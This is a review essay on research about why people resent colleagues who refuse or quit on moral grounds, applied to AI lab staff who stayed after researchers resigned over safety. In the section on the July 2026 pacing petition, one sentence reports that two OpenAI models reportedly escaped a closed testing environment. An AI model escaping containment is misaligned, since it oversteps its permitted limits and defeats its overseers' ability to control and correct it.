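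The claim that actors react worse than observers deserves less confidence. Three studies from one team support it, and Holubar's replication couldn't have detected it. The self-affirmation remedy has the least support. It rests on a single original study that lacked the right control group, and the only direct attempt to repeat it failed, though that attempt was poorly done.

An effect of 0.48 would also leave a lot of room for individual differences. If we picked at random one participant who had rated a rebel and one who had rated an obedient person, the rebel would get the lower rating about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Even if people who stay at an AI lab react exactly as Holubar's participants did, many of them will think well of a colleague who leaves on principle.

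## Why would people resent someone who refuses on principle?

According to Monin, a refusal can make other people doubt their own morality, and they put the refuser down to protect themselves. Other psychologists explain hostility to dissenters without appealing to guilt, for instance as a reaction to disloyalty. These explanations lead to different predictions about who in an AI company would resent a colleague for resigning. Suppose a researcher called Dana leaves such a company because she thinks the work is too dangerous, and Tom, who does the same job, stays.

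### How a refusal can hurt

Monin starts from an older distinction in social psychology. We compare our opinions with other people's to find out what is right, and our abilities with theirs to find out how good we are. Morality involves both, because a person has to work out the right thing to do and then manage to do it, and Tom can fall short of Dana at either step.

If Tom already agrees that the work is wrong, Dana has acted on a belief that he holds but hasn't acted on. Monin calls the resulting feeling moral inferiority. It is like losing at a sport whose rules both players accept, except that most people care more about being moral than about being skilled at something.

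If Tom has never considered whether the work is wrong, he may start to wonder. Monin calls this moral confusion, and thinks it hurts more than being wrong about a stock or a politician. Someone like Dana can also show others an option they had not noticed. It may never have occurred to Tom that a person in his job could stop.

Tom may also imagine that Dana is judging him morally, which is called anticipated moral reproach. Criticising someone's morals, unlike criticising their athletic performance, implies that your own are at least as good. So if Tom suspects Dana of judging him, he will also suspect her of feeling superior, and he can resent that even if he thinks she is completely wrong. Monin gives the example of a driver who doesn't see fuel consumption as a moral issue but still finds hybrid owners sanctimonious.

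People may respond with elevation instead of resentment. Monin also discusses this warm feeling, which people get from seeing unexpected goodness and which makes them want to do good themselves. He reports that the gap between actors and observers was widest among people who said being moral was central to who they are, and among those who often compare their abilities with other people's. If that holds in AI companies, a resignation should bother the most conscientious employees most. But detecting differences like these takes an even larger sample than detecting the gap itself, so this is weak evidence.

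### Suspicion, trivialization and rejection

Monin thinks people choose a defence according to what the facts allow. Suspicion attacks the motive, which is the easiest target. Since nobody can deny that Dana resigned, Tom might speculate about why and say, "She'll have a book deal by Christmas."

If Dana has clearly gained nothing by leaving, Tom can admit that she meant well and call her naive instead: "She's a lovely person, but she has no idea how the world works." Monin connects this trivialization with research on games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Players who exploited others tended to see cooperators as moral but weak.

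Sometimes the rebel is so clearly sincere and tough that Tom can't credibly call her a fraud or weak. He can still dislike her, since nobody has to justify their taste in people. He might say, "I can't fault what she did. I just never enjoyed working with her." Monin expects this kind of rejection to be common with moral rebels, because refusing when everyone else has gone along takes some strength.

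If he is right, a researcher who gives up stock by leaving should face less suspicion, and more condescension or dislike, than one who keeps it. That is a guess. Chung (2021) observes in *Mechanisms of Moral Derogation Towards Social Movement Supporters* that researchers have mostly studied rejection and paid little attention to the other two defences.

### Was it really about feeling judged?

The 2008 experiments did not rule out two more mundane explanations. Actors may have criticised the rebel to protect their image in front of the experimenter, which psychologists call self-presentation, because praising someone who refused would have made their own choice look bad. Actors may also have stuck to their first impression of the task. Someone who has just done the burglary line-up as an ordinary puzzle already thinks of it as harmless, so a complaint about racism looks like an overreaction.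 In that case actors would think the rebel was mistaken without feeling judged.

O'Connor and Monin (2016) tested both possibilities in *When principled deviance becomes moral threat* and concluded from their first study that neither explains the dislike. Their second study separated two things a moral rebel does at once, taking a principled stand and refusing to go along, and both seemed to contribute to the dislike. They concluded, as Monin and colleagues had in 2008, that people reject a moral person because they imagine that person would reject them.

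AI researchers can take a stand without leaving, as the employees who signed the July 2026 letter did, or leave without taking a stand, by resigning without giving a reason. O'Connor and Monin's results suggest that colleagues would resent either of them less than they resent someone who leaves on principle.

The first-impression explanation could still matter in AI labs, even if it fails in experiments. A participant has had a few minutes to decide that a line-up task is harmless, but an employee may have spent years concluding that his work is acceptable, and may have good reasons for thinking so. Monin helped write both papers, so a similar result from an unconnected team would be more convincing.

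People can also become defensive when nobody has raised a moral issue. In another pair of experiments, participants who finished a tedious task and then saw someone else quit rated themselves as more moral than the quitter. Those who only did the task, or only saw someone quit, did not. The quitter seems to have made the others feel foolish for putting up with the task, and they responded by treating their persistence as a virtue. The effect disappeared when participants first thought about a personal quality they valued. If something similar happens in AI companies, employees who stay would probably also look down on a colleague who left because the job was dull.

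### Disloyalty

Tom might resent Dana for abandoning the team, whatever her reasons. *How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition* (Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments on defectors, who leave a group to join a competing one, and deserters, who just leave. The experiments used both groups that participants already identified with and groups created for the research. Participants rated members who kept to the group's norms more favourably than those who did not. The thesis *The Roles Of Ingroup Identification, Prior Commitment, And Group Needs* reports that people who identified more strongly with their group judged defectors more harshly.

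In these terms, Jan Leike defected from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Jacob Coxon deserted the industry. Joining a competitor looks like the worse betrayal, so if disloyalty causes the resentment, OpenAI's staff should have resented Leike more than a colleague who left AI altogether. Monin's account suggests they would resent the colleague more, because Leike condemned only one employer, whereas someone who leaves the industry casts doubt on everyone still in it.

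Employees of a rival company would be a better test. When a researcher quits Anthropic, staff at OpenAI lose nothing and may even be pleased, but they do the same work and could feel just as judged. If they resented the leaver too, disloyalty couldn't easily explain it. Coxon is a poor test because he had previously left OpenAI, so his former colleagues there could also feel abandoned.

Loyalty to a group can sometimes work in a dissenter's favor. Levine and Marques describe research in which groups welcomed members who took the group's own position to an extreme, because those members made the group more distinct from its rivals. Employees who are proud of Anthropic's caution might see a leaver who wanted more caution the same way. Leavers may not think they have been disloyal. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) contrasts dissenters who knowingly put principle above loyalty with those who believe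 that real commitment sometimes means confronting the group. A researcher who quits because she thinks the company has betrayed its mission may well think that the people who stayed are the disloyal ones.

Psychologists who study loyalty often cite the "black sheep effect", in which people judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, pointed out that many of the supporting studies were tiny, including one that divided 37 people among four groups. They ran six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States and found no difference (d = −0.01, 95% CI [−0.07, 0.06]).

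That interval is probably too narrow, because Bonetto and colleagues seem to have counted several ratings from the same participant as independent observations. With 1,132 people in two groups, the interval should run from about −0.13 to 0.11, which still excludes an effect anywhere near as large as those in the moral rebel experiments.

Participants, though, judged sports fans who started a brawl, a person with homophobic opinions and somebody who never changed his mind. None of these people had left a group or refused to do anything. The insiders shared only a nationality, an age group or student status with the participants, a much weaker tie than several years on the same team. The results are strong evidence against a general rule that groups judge their own members most harshly, but weaker evidence about how people judge a colleague who leaves.

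In *Derogating benevolent behavior of deviant in-group members*, Cramwinckel, van den Bos and colleagues (2016) did find a black sheep effect. They asked 154 heterosexual Christians in the Dutch Bible Belt about a couple who planned to adopt an orphan who would otherwise die. On a seven-point scale, participants gave a lesbian couple an average of 2.62 when the description didn't mention religion and 1.99 when it called the couple devout Christians (d ≈ 0.7). For a heterosexual couple, being Christian raised the rating from 5.43 to 6.22. One possible reason for the conflict with Bonetto and colleagues is that the lesbian couple broke a norm central to the participants' religious identity, whereas brawling has little to do with being American.

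But participants probably didn't see the lesbian couple as fellow Christians. They rated the "devout" couple's religiousness at an average of 1.70 out of 7. They also rated the couple's reasons for wanting to adopt as far more selfish than the heterosexual Christians' reasons (6.13 versus 1.46). Nothing in the study had made participants feel guilty about orphans. People can evidently be very suspicious of a good deed just because they disapprove of the person doing it, so we shouldn't assume that everyone who questions a leaver's motives has a bad conscience.

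Disloyalty probably contributes to the resentment when a close colleague leaves, especially for a competitor. But it can't explain much of the dislike in the line-up experiments, where the rebel was a stranger who hadn't abandoned anyone.

### Criticism from newcomers, in front of outsiders

People may object more to who a critic is than to what the critic says. In two experiments reported in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Australians reacted less defensively when another Australian criticised the country than when a foreigner did, regardless of the foreigner's experience of Australia. They were more receptive to the insider because they thought the criticism was meant to be constructive. However, a third experiment showed that people can be less receptive to an insider who lacks experience.

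On this explanation, the four months Coxon says he spent at Anthropic would count against him, and colleagues would listen more patiently to the same complaint from someone who had worked there for years. If colleagues instead resent feeling judged, long service should, if anything, increase their resentment, because a veteran would be harder to dismiss as someone unlike them. To test this, we would need to compare leavers who made similar accusations after very different lengths of service. Resigning may also turn an insider into an outsider, at least to colleagues who no longer believe the person wants to help the company.

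How people react to a critic also depends on the critic's audience. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) compared people who voiced criticism of their own group to fellow members with people who voiced it to outsiders. Across three experiments, participants thought going to outsiders was less appropriate and felt more negatively about critics who did it. In one experiment, they also rated those critics' personalities lower and thought they did the group more damage.

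If publicity is what angers colleagues, a thread on X with more than 100 million views should anger them much more than the same words in an internal memo. Monin's account predicts a smaller difference, because the memo contains the same reproach and is addressed directly to the people who stayed. Someone who resigned with a harsh internal message that never leaked would make a useful comparison, although outsiders would struggle to find one.

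### Competing to look good

Chung counts hostility towards generous players in economic games as a form of do-gooder derogation, citing Pleasant and Barclay (2018). Guilt is one possible reason for this hostility, and competition is another. A very generous player makes everyone else look stingy, so anyone who doesn't want to give as much can gain by damaging that player's reputation.

Employees who stay at an AI company also have reputations to protect. Friends, potential recruits and regulators may ask why they didn't leave when a colleague did. If competition over reputation explains the hostility, employees should disparage the leaver mainly to people whose good opinion they want, and have little reason to do so in an anonymous survey. If the hostility comes from feeling judged, some of it should show up there too.

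### Does the judge have to share the rebel's standard?

Dana's resignation can make Tom feel guilty only if he at least half believes the danger is real. If he thinks it is imaginary, he has no more reason to feel morally inferior than an atheist who works on the Sabbath. He may still be annoyed that she might look down on him, like the driver who dislikes hybrid owners. But Minson and Monin found only a small effect when they prompted meat-eaters to think about being judged, so this annoyance may be mild.

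This condition matters for AI labs because people there disagree about how dangerous the work is. If Coxon is right that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes better than OpenAI's, Anthropic's staff have more reason to feel guilty when a colleague leaves, and on Monin's account they should also be more resentful.

The best test of this idea produced the opposite result. In *Evaluating others if they stand up for their moral convictions*, Cramwinckel, van den Bos and van Dijk (2021) asked 207 students in Utrecht to write an essay either for or against gay rights. Most of the students supported gay rights, so writing against gay rights usually meant arguing against their own values. Everyone then read about another participant who had refused, on moral grounds, to write one of the two essays.

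Students thought the person who refused to write the anti-gay essay was more moral, competent and sociable than the person who refused to write the pro-gay one. Which essay the students had written themselves made no detectable difference. An earlier summary in Dutch, *Gedeelde Waarden in Confrontaties met Morele Weigeraars* (2013), almost certainly describes the same experiment, and adds that students who were more positive about homosexuality gave higher ratings to the person who refused to write the anti-gay essay.

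A second experiment used a different comparison, because almost any refuser would look good beside someone who won't write in favour of gay rights. This time the students all wrote the anti-gay essay, and the other participant refused either on principle or because an injury prevented typing. Students still thought well of the principled refuser. Reading about the principled refusal lowered their opinion of themselves, but only if they expected the experimenter to read their essay.

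These results should make us less confident in Monin's claim that people who went along are harsher on a rebel than people who didn't. The students who wrote anti-gay essays had done something they believed was wrong and then met someone who had refused, which is very close to the 2008 speech experiment. Those who wrote pro-gay essays were more or less observers. The first Utrecht experiment had about 50 people per group, making it larger than any of the 2008 studies that compared actors with observers. However, it didn't include an obedient person for comparison, and Cramwinckel and colleagues don't regard it as a decisive test.

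Cramwinckel and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because people who did the line-up or tasted the sausage probably saw nothing wrong with it until somebody objected, whereas the essay writers knew from the start that they were arguing against their own beliefs. Perhaps we resent someone who tells us we have done wrong, but admire someone who did what we already wished we had done. The speech experiment doesn't fit this explanation, but it included only 60 people.

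If this is right, the AI researchers who agree most with a colleague who leaves may admire him and think less of themselves. The most resentful may be those who accept that AI is dangerous but have settled on a reason for staying, and now hear from him that the reason isn't good enough.

At the University of Kent, Chung studied people in roughly that position, who accept a movement's goal but reject what it asks of them. In a pilot study, 30 students rated kindness to animals 6.73 out of 7 on average, but a vegan diet 3.80. In the main survey, 105 people chose the demand they most objected to from a list covering six movements. They supported the movement's goal (5.99) but firmly rejected the demand (1.67), then rated criticisms of the movement's supporters.

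They agreed most strongly that the demand would have bad consequences (5.82) and that it wouldn't solve the problem (5.36). They agreed less that supporters felt morally superior (4.75) or were hypocrites (4.09). People who supported the demand less were much more likely to predict bad consequences (r = −.63), but not significantly more likely to accuse supporters of feeling superior (r = −.17).

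Chung argues that people may criticise in this way because they believe a demand has no moral merit and object to others acting as if it did, rather than to defend themselves. If guilt caused the criticism, we might expect those who cared most about the goal to be the most critical, but Chung found no significant relationship. However, nearly everyone surveyed supported the goal, which would make such a relationship hard to detect. Participants also rated criticisms that Chung had supplied, and might not have made them unprompted.

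Based on this evidence, an employee who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe but rejects the call to stop work would mostly argue about consequences. Tom would say that Dana's leaving achieves nothing, and he could say this out of guilt or because he believes it.

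## How do coworkers treat colleagues who object, report or quit?

People who have done something themselves often see a colleague who refuses to do it as cold, especially if the colleague is junior, but few say they would punish that person. Colleagues who report wrongdoing can fare much worse, partly because managers can fire or demote them. Researchers know very little about how coworkers regard someone who quits on principle, because they have mostly studied people who objected or reported, and their work on quitting concerns ordinary turnover.

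All three acts matter here because a researcher who leaves an AI company may well object to the work in meetings, resign, and then tell the public what worried her.

### Objecting

*When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments on "moral objection", meaning opposing a morally questionable practice or refusing to take part in it. Whistleblowers usually reveal clear wrongdoing to people who didn't know about it, whereas objectors address people who already know and have often joined in. An engineer who tells her own team that its work is reckless is an objector.

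In the first experiment, 239 working adults recalled a time when a coworker did something unethical and they themselves did nothing about it. The most common incidents were theft, rude or degrading treatment, and sexual harassment. The experimenters then randomly assigned each participant to think of another member of their work group who either had or had not taken action, and who had either many subordinates or none. Participants rated how warm, pleasant and nice that person was.

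The second experiment used much the same design as the burglary line-up, but with a hiring decision. Working online, 186 full-time employees chose a manager for a small hotel from three candidates. The experimenters had made the white man the obvious choice and described the other two, a Black man and a white woman, in stereotyped ways. Participants then read the answer of someone who had either picked the white man or refused to choose because the task was biased. That person supposedly held either a senior or a junior job in the hotel industry.

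The third study took place in a laboratory, where 134 students each wrote part of a team report on whether a furnishings company should start selling handmade rugs. The materials mentioned that rug makers often use child labour, although the supplier promised not to. Near the end, a teammate, who was actually a computer script, announced in the group chat either that they had finished their part or that they would not finish it because of the child labour. The teammate was presented as either the team's appointed leader or an ordinary member.

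The table gives the average warmth ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Junior, went along | Junior, objected | Senior, went along | Senior, objected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remembered coworkers | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
| Hiring task | 5.06 | 3.16 | 4.75 | 3.62 |
| Team report | 5.56 | 3.82 | 5.61 | 4.70 |

Participants in the hiring and team tasks rated objectors as much less warm than people who went along. For junior objectors the gap was about 1.7 or 1.8 standard deviations, several times the 0.48 in Holubar's replication. But these participants rated only warmth, and someone who curtly refuses a task and calls it offensive probably does seem colder than someone who politely completes it. Participants could rate an objector as cold and still respect them.

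Objectors fared much better when participants recalled coworkers. On average across both ranks, they seemed no colder than coworkers who had kept quiet. The penalty for junior objectors depended on a statistical adjustment for how well participants had got on with them beforehand. Without the adjustment, the gap shrank from 0.54 to 0.25 and was no longer significant. Participants who recalled an objector tended to report a slightly better relationship. If the objection had itself improved the relationship, or participants' memory of it, the adjustment would have hidden a real benefit of speaking up. Wellman and colleagues also cite research linking speaking up at work with better performance evaluations.

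They suggest that the remembered objectors did better because most of them had spoken out without refusing to do any required work. It may also matter that these objectors had confronted a thief or a bully, so the reproach to the participants, who had only failed to intervene, was weaker. Quitting an AI company on principle is more like the refusals in the other two experiments, because the leaver stops doing what her colleagues continue to do.

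### Would colleagues punish an objector?

Participants in the hiring and team tasks also rated how likely they would be to mistreat the other person, such as by insulting them, pressuring them or being deliberately unfriendly, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The average for a junior objector was 1.85 in the hiring task and 1.98 in the team task, compared with 1.42 and 1.26 for a junior person who went along. These differences were significant, but all the averages are close to the bottom of the scale. People may underreport such intentions because few like to admit them. For senior people, objecting made no significant difference.

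The students in the team task also wrote a paragraph of feedback that they believed their teammate would read. Two coders who didn't know the hypotheses scored each message from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative). Messages to teammates who had finished their part averaged 1.47, and messages to those who had refused averaged 3.48. The messages to refusers varied widely. One student called the refusal selfish and doubted that the teammate would keep a job, while another thanked the teammate for remembering the children when everybody else had got caught up in profits.

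The teammates who sent angry messages may have been upset about the prize money as well as about feeling judged. Each member of the team with the best report would receive $50, so a member who left a section unwritten hurt the others' chances of winning. People who work with someone who quits have a similar complaint, because they have to finish her projects. But the lost prize can't explain all of the anger at ordinary members, because an unfinished section hurt the team just as much when the leader refused to write it, and leaders who refused got much milder feedback, averaging 2.60.

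Students don't seem to have been polite to leaders out of deference, since they were, if anything, harsher on leaders who finished the work (2.06) than on ordinary members who did (1.47). Wellman and colleagues think people expect those in authority to take moral stands and juniors to do as they are told.

Their first experiment supports this account for senior people. Participants thought it more appropriate for a senior coworker to object than to keep quiet, and this statistically explained part of why senior objectors seemed warmer. But they didn't think it less appropriate for a junior coworker to object, so broken expectations can't be the reason junior objectors seemed colder.

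If the effect of rank carries over to resignations, colleagues should be more forgiving of someone like Jan Leike, who co-led a team, than of a 27-year-old researcher like Jacob Coxon. Expertise may also help, as Wellman and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect when they tested it in the hiring task. This distinction matters in AI companies, where someone can be a leading expert without managing anybody.

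Everyone in these experiments had gone along with the practice, so the results can't show whether uninvolved people would have been kinder to the objector.

### Reporting

People can dislike someone for reporting a colleague even when they think reporting was right. Trevino and Victor predicted in *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior* (1992) that group members would approve more of reporting when the misconduct threatened their own interests and when reporting was part of everyone's job. Two studies with hypothetical scenarios gave mixed results on both predictions, but in both studies, participants who considered a reporter highly ethical also found that person unlikable. A workplace survey gave the findings some support.

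This looks much like the defence that Monin calls rejection, but Trevino and Victor didn't test whether a guilty conscience caused the dislike. Participants may simply have thought that a highly ethical person would be tiring to be around, or might report them next.

Real whistleblowers often suffer much more than dislike. *What Happens After Whistleblowing* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies. In one, 69 percent of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire. In another, which covered 92 whistleblowers in several countries, 63 percent had been dismissed, 62 percent had been demoted or given more menial work, and 28 percent had resigned. At an American military base, by contrast, 37 percent of identified whistleblowers had experienced any retaliation.

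The figures vary so much partly because the researchers counted different things in different workplaces. People whose employers ruined them are probably easier to find, and keener to take part in a study, than people whose managers quietly dealt with their complaints. Some whistleblowers also reported thanks, promotions and support from their peers.

Retaliation may depend less on who the whistleblower is than on where she works. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and concluded that features of the context might be the best predictors of retaliation. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (2008) reports that both men and women at a military base experienced more retaliation if they lacked support from others, but that having little power was significantly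 related to retaliation only for men. The evidence from real workplaces therefore only partly supports Wellman and colleagues' findings about rank.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that personal and situational characteristics were more strongly related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they did. The same could easily be true of what people say about how they would treat a whistleblower, which is a reason to be careful with experiments that only measure intentions.

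### Do bystanders turn on whistleblowers?

Managers decide on dismissals and demotions, and they may be protecting themselves or the company, so these decisions don't show what ordinary colleagues think. Do-gooder derogation would predict hostility from people who weren't accused of anything but knew about the wrongdoing and said nothing. Monin made this prediction in an interview for Buzzsaw's *Do-gooder derogation and the competition to be moral*, arguing that someone who speaks up reproaches everyone who stayed silent.

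In two experiments, with roughly 250 and 220 participants, people imagined being an employee who had no part in a theft but knew about it and knew that a coworker had reported it. In both experiments, they were more willing to ostracise that coworker than the thief.

So bystanders can be hostile, at least in a hypothetical office, but apparently not for the reason Monin gives. Their readiness to ostracise the reporter depended on how much they liked that person, which depended on how moral they thought the reporting was. They seem to have been punishing what they saw as bad behaviour, perhaps because they dislike people who tell on coworkers. Trevino and Victor's participants, who disliked reporters they considered highly ethical, are closer to do-gooder derogation. The two findings needn't conflict, since some people may disapprove of reporting while others approve of it and still don't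 want the reporter as a friend.

Another reason, suggested by evidence from real workplaces, is that colleagues follow the boss. In South Korea, researchers surveyed 72 people who had exposed wrongdoing to the media or the authorities and kept their jobs. Superiors mostly bullied them through their work. The most frequent complaint was excessive monitoring, which happened almost weekly on average. Colleagues' bullying was more personal and social, a type that typically includes gossip, rumours and sarcasm.

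Bullying by superiors was the strongest predictor of bullying by colleagues. Colleagues may have copied their managers, tried to please them, or concluded that nobody would stop the bullying. Something else, such as how much the disclosure hurt the company, could also have provoked both groups. The whistleblowers supplied all the data, and someone who feels persecuted by a manager may be quicker to see hostility in a colleague's joke.

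Whistleblowers reported less frequent bullying when colleagues understood why they had spoken out. Support from the government or campaign groups made no significant difference. If colleagues were hostile mainly because they felt morally outdone, understanding the whistleblower's reasons shouldn't have helped much and might have made them feel worse. However, whistleblowers who said their colleagues "understood" may have meant only that those colleagues were kind.

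It can also be hard to say who counts as a bystander. *Why good guys finish last* (Sumanth, Mayer and Kay, 2011) notes that whistleblowers often suffer retaliation from people who stand to benefit from the wrongdoing. At an AI company where most employees own shares, those who benefit could include people who had no part in the work a colleague criticised.

### Quitting

In *When friends leave*, Krackhardt and Porter (1985) studied how turnover relates to the attitudes of employees who stay. Other researchers usually cite the paper for the surprising finding that people whose friends had left became more satisfied with their jobs and more committed to their employer.

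The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. Suppose Tom and Dana have lunch together every day and complain about the same things. When Dana quits, Tom loses her company, which ought to make his job less pleasant. But he also now has to ask himself why he puts up with a job that she wouldn't. Quitting as well would be hard, and it is easier to decide that the job is better than they used to say. If he had barely known Dana, he could assume that she was hard to please, but he knows her well and trusts her judgement, so he has more need to convince himself that staying is right.

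Tom can justify staying without thinking any less of Dana. He might tell himself that the job suits him and didn't suit her. He could also put her down, since her decision counts for less if she was burnt out or naive. A rise in job satisfaction would therefore suggest that people are justifying their choice to stay, but it would not show that they resent the person who left.

Layoffs make a useful comparison because the people who leave haven't chosen to go. Their departure gives Tom no reason to doubt his own decision, so losing friends should simply upset him. *Network destruction*, a field study at a consumer electronics firm that had cut staff, found that employees did react badly to losing friends. They reacted well to losing coworkers who held positions similar to their own in the firm's social network, and became more satisfied with their chances of promotion.

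Together, the two findings fit the dissonance explanation, but they come from different organisations and researchers, so we shouldn't put much weight on the contrast. At an AI company, the colleague whose job most resembles Dana's has the most reason to feel judged when she resigns, but the promotion result suggests he may also have the most to gain from the vacancy. If he seems untroubled by her departure, he might not resent her, or he might be looking forward to taking her job.

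People who stay can also look more satisfied without having rationalised anything. *Predicting employee turnover from communication networks* hypothesises that employees with more ties to leavers are more likely to leave. Suppose Dana quits, and seven of her ten friends at work rate their satisfaction at 6 out of 7 while the other three rate theirs at 3, for an average of 5.1. If the three unhappy friends also quit, the average among those who remain rises to 6. To rule this out, researchers need to measure the same people before and after the departure. Even then, the mood may improve just because someone who had complained for months has gone.

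### Resigning in protest

These studies concern ordinary turnover and layoffs, but people who stay have more to explain when a colleague resigns in protest. If Dana leaves because she thinks the work could kill people, her reason applies equally to Tom, as it wouldn't if she were moving nearer her parents. He can't answer it by saying that they wanted different things from a job. If the dissonance account is right, he should feel more pressure to justify staying and be more tempted to find fault with her or her argument.

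Tom could also react in the opposite way. A colleague who objects but stays can keep raising the matter at every meeting, and pressure from her coworkers might make her stop. They have less to gain from pressuring Dana once she has left. Tom may even find it easier to admire her when he no longer has to argue with her every week.

Few studies measure how people regard a former colleague who left for moral reasons. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 31 covered only the whistleblower's perspective and two covered only the wrongdoer's. One covered other people, such as peers, and it appears to be the pair of experiments on ostracising someone who reported a theft. The reviewers excluded 656 of the 1,077 papers they found because the journals weren't on a list used by Australian business schools, so they may have missed relevant psychology research. The Korean researchers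 wanted to study bullying at work, so they excluded from their initial 143 whistleblowers those who had quit around the time they spoke out. The people they excluded were the ones most like a researcher who resigns from an AI company.

Once Dana has left, her former colleagues can't exclude her from meetings or stop talking to her at lunch. They can still gossip about her, refuse her a reference, advise a friend at another company not to hire her, or criticise her in public. She may never hear about most of this, so surveys of people who leave would miss much of the hostility. Whistleblowers who keep their jobs can at least report how people treat them.

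Researchers could study the people who stayed by adapting Wellman and colleagues' first experiment. They could randomly assign employees to recall either a colleague who resigned on principle or one who left for a better offer, then have them rate that person anonymously. They would also need to ask how well each employee got on with the person before the resignation, and whether the employee had to take over any of the person's work. They could include employees from departments outside the disputed work as uninvolved observers.

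## How have lab employees who stayed responded to those who left?

Employees who stayed have mostly been polite in public about colleagues who left on principle, and several openly agreed with Jacob Coxon. No resignation became known for an insult from someone who stayed. This is some evidence against do-gooder derogation in AI labs, but it is limited because few employees spoke, the best known of them work on safety, and they mostly commented on whether Coxon's claims were true rather than on what they thought of him.

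### Jan Leike and the right to warn

When Leike criticised OpenAI in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that he was sad Leike was leaving and agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The next day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a joint response. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

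Leike had accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety, so Altman and Brockman had more reason to feel defensive than anyone else at the company. They also had the most reason to hide it, since attacking a safety researcher would have seemed to prove his point. We can infer little from their courtesy about how they felt, and even less about how ordinary employees felt.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her own departure from OpenAI a few days later, suggested that the company was creating divisions among its teams, according to Fortune (2024). If she was right, some employees may have distrusted the safety researchers before any of them quit. Hostility arising from that distrust would look like resentment of people for leaving, even though it had nothing to do with feeling judged.

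In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, signed the letter. So did four people who still worked at OpenAI, all of whom withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab who signed openly.

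Those four employees who stayed sided with the people who had left but hid it. Others who say nothing about a resignation may be hiding sympathy as easily as resentment. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He pointed to the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff, not to hostile teammates.

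### Silence after Mrinank Sharma

Colleagues seem to have said little in public when Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. paddo says silence from inside the company was the normal response to resignations before Coxon's. That account overlooks Altman and Brockman's replies to Leike, but it fits Sharma's case.

The silence could have mundane explanations. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, so colleagues may not have felt that another farewell needed an answer. Sharma's letter was also so cryptic that colleagues would have found it hard to publicly agree or disagree with him.

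### The July letter on pacing

In July 2026, employees across the leading labs signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support a mechanism for deliberately pacing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They signed it after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed testing environment, Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The signers included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

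Reports put the number of signatures at more than 1,100 or more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of them came from OpenAI employees. That is around a third of the total, but a minority of OpenAI's thousands of employees.

The petition, which wasn't a response to anyone's resignation, probably affected how stayers responded to Coxon two months later. Hundreds of his colleagues and former colleagues had already said under their own names that development might need to slow down. That made agreeing with him much safer than it would have been in 2024, when OpenAI staff would sign a milder letter only anonymously.

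Signing may also have changed how much a resignation stung. Someone who signed can tell himself that he has taken a stand too, which might protect his self-image as Monin and colleagues hoped the eight-minute essay would. But he has also endorsed the view that the work may be going too fast, and then gone back to doing it. If people feel most reproached when they share the rebel's standard, Coxon's departure should have stung signers most. We don't know which effect was stronger, or whether either occurred.

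### "Jacob is correct here"

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, at Anthropic. Within about a day of Coxon's thread, he wrote on X, "Jacob is correct here", adding that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Stanciuc quotes the rest of the reply, where Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

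Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Paddo also attributes those words to Marks, citing Fortune, but in the Fortune article Lichtenberg attributes them only to Benton.

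Hubinger and Marks agreed that the danger is serious, whereas people who feel judged for taking part in something dangerous can defend themselves by playing down the danger or saying that the critic is exaggerating. Marks even gave commercial pressure as a reason the work continues, which is unflattering to the people doing it. Their responses are the best evidence that at least some employees who stayed did not retaliate when they felt reproached.

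Their replies also helped Coxon. Paddo argues that the thread spread so far because current employees confirmed it. This probably overstates their influence, since Lichtenberg shows that the public had already turned against data centres. But anyone at Anthropic who wanted to diminish Coxon could have said nothing and left him to look like a newcomer with an extreme opinion.

Zeteo, a news site, collected statements from eight other people who had given warnings, six of them current lab employees. Three worked at Anthropic (Hubinger, Anna Wang and Drake Thomas), two at OpenAI (Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams) and one at Google DeepMind (Andreas Kirsch). Thomas apparently wrote that he would burn his equity to the ground for a slightly better chance of humanity surviving. Kirsch seems to have expected his post to get him into trouble.

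The two OpenAI employees echoed Coxon's warning even though they had more cause to be offended than staff at Anthropic. He had written that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, but described Anthropic's staff as understanding the danger.

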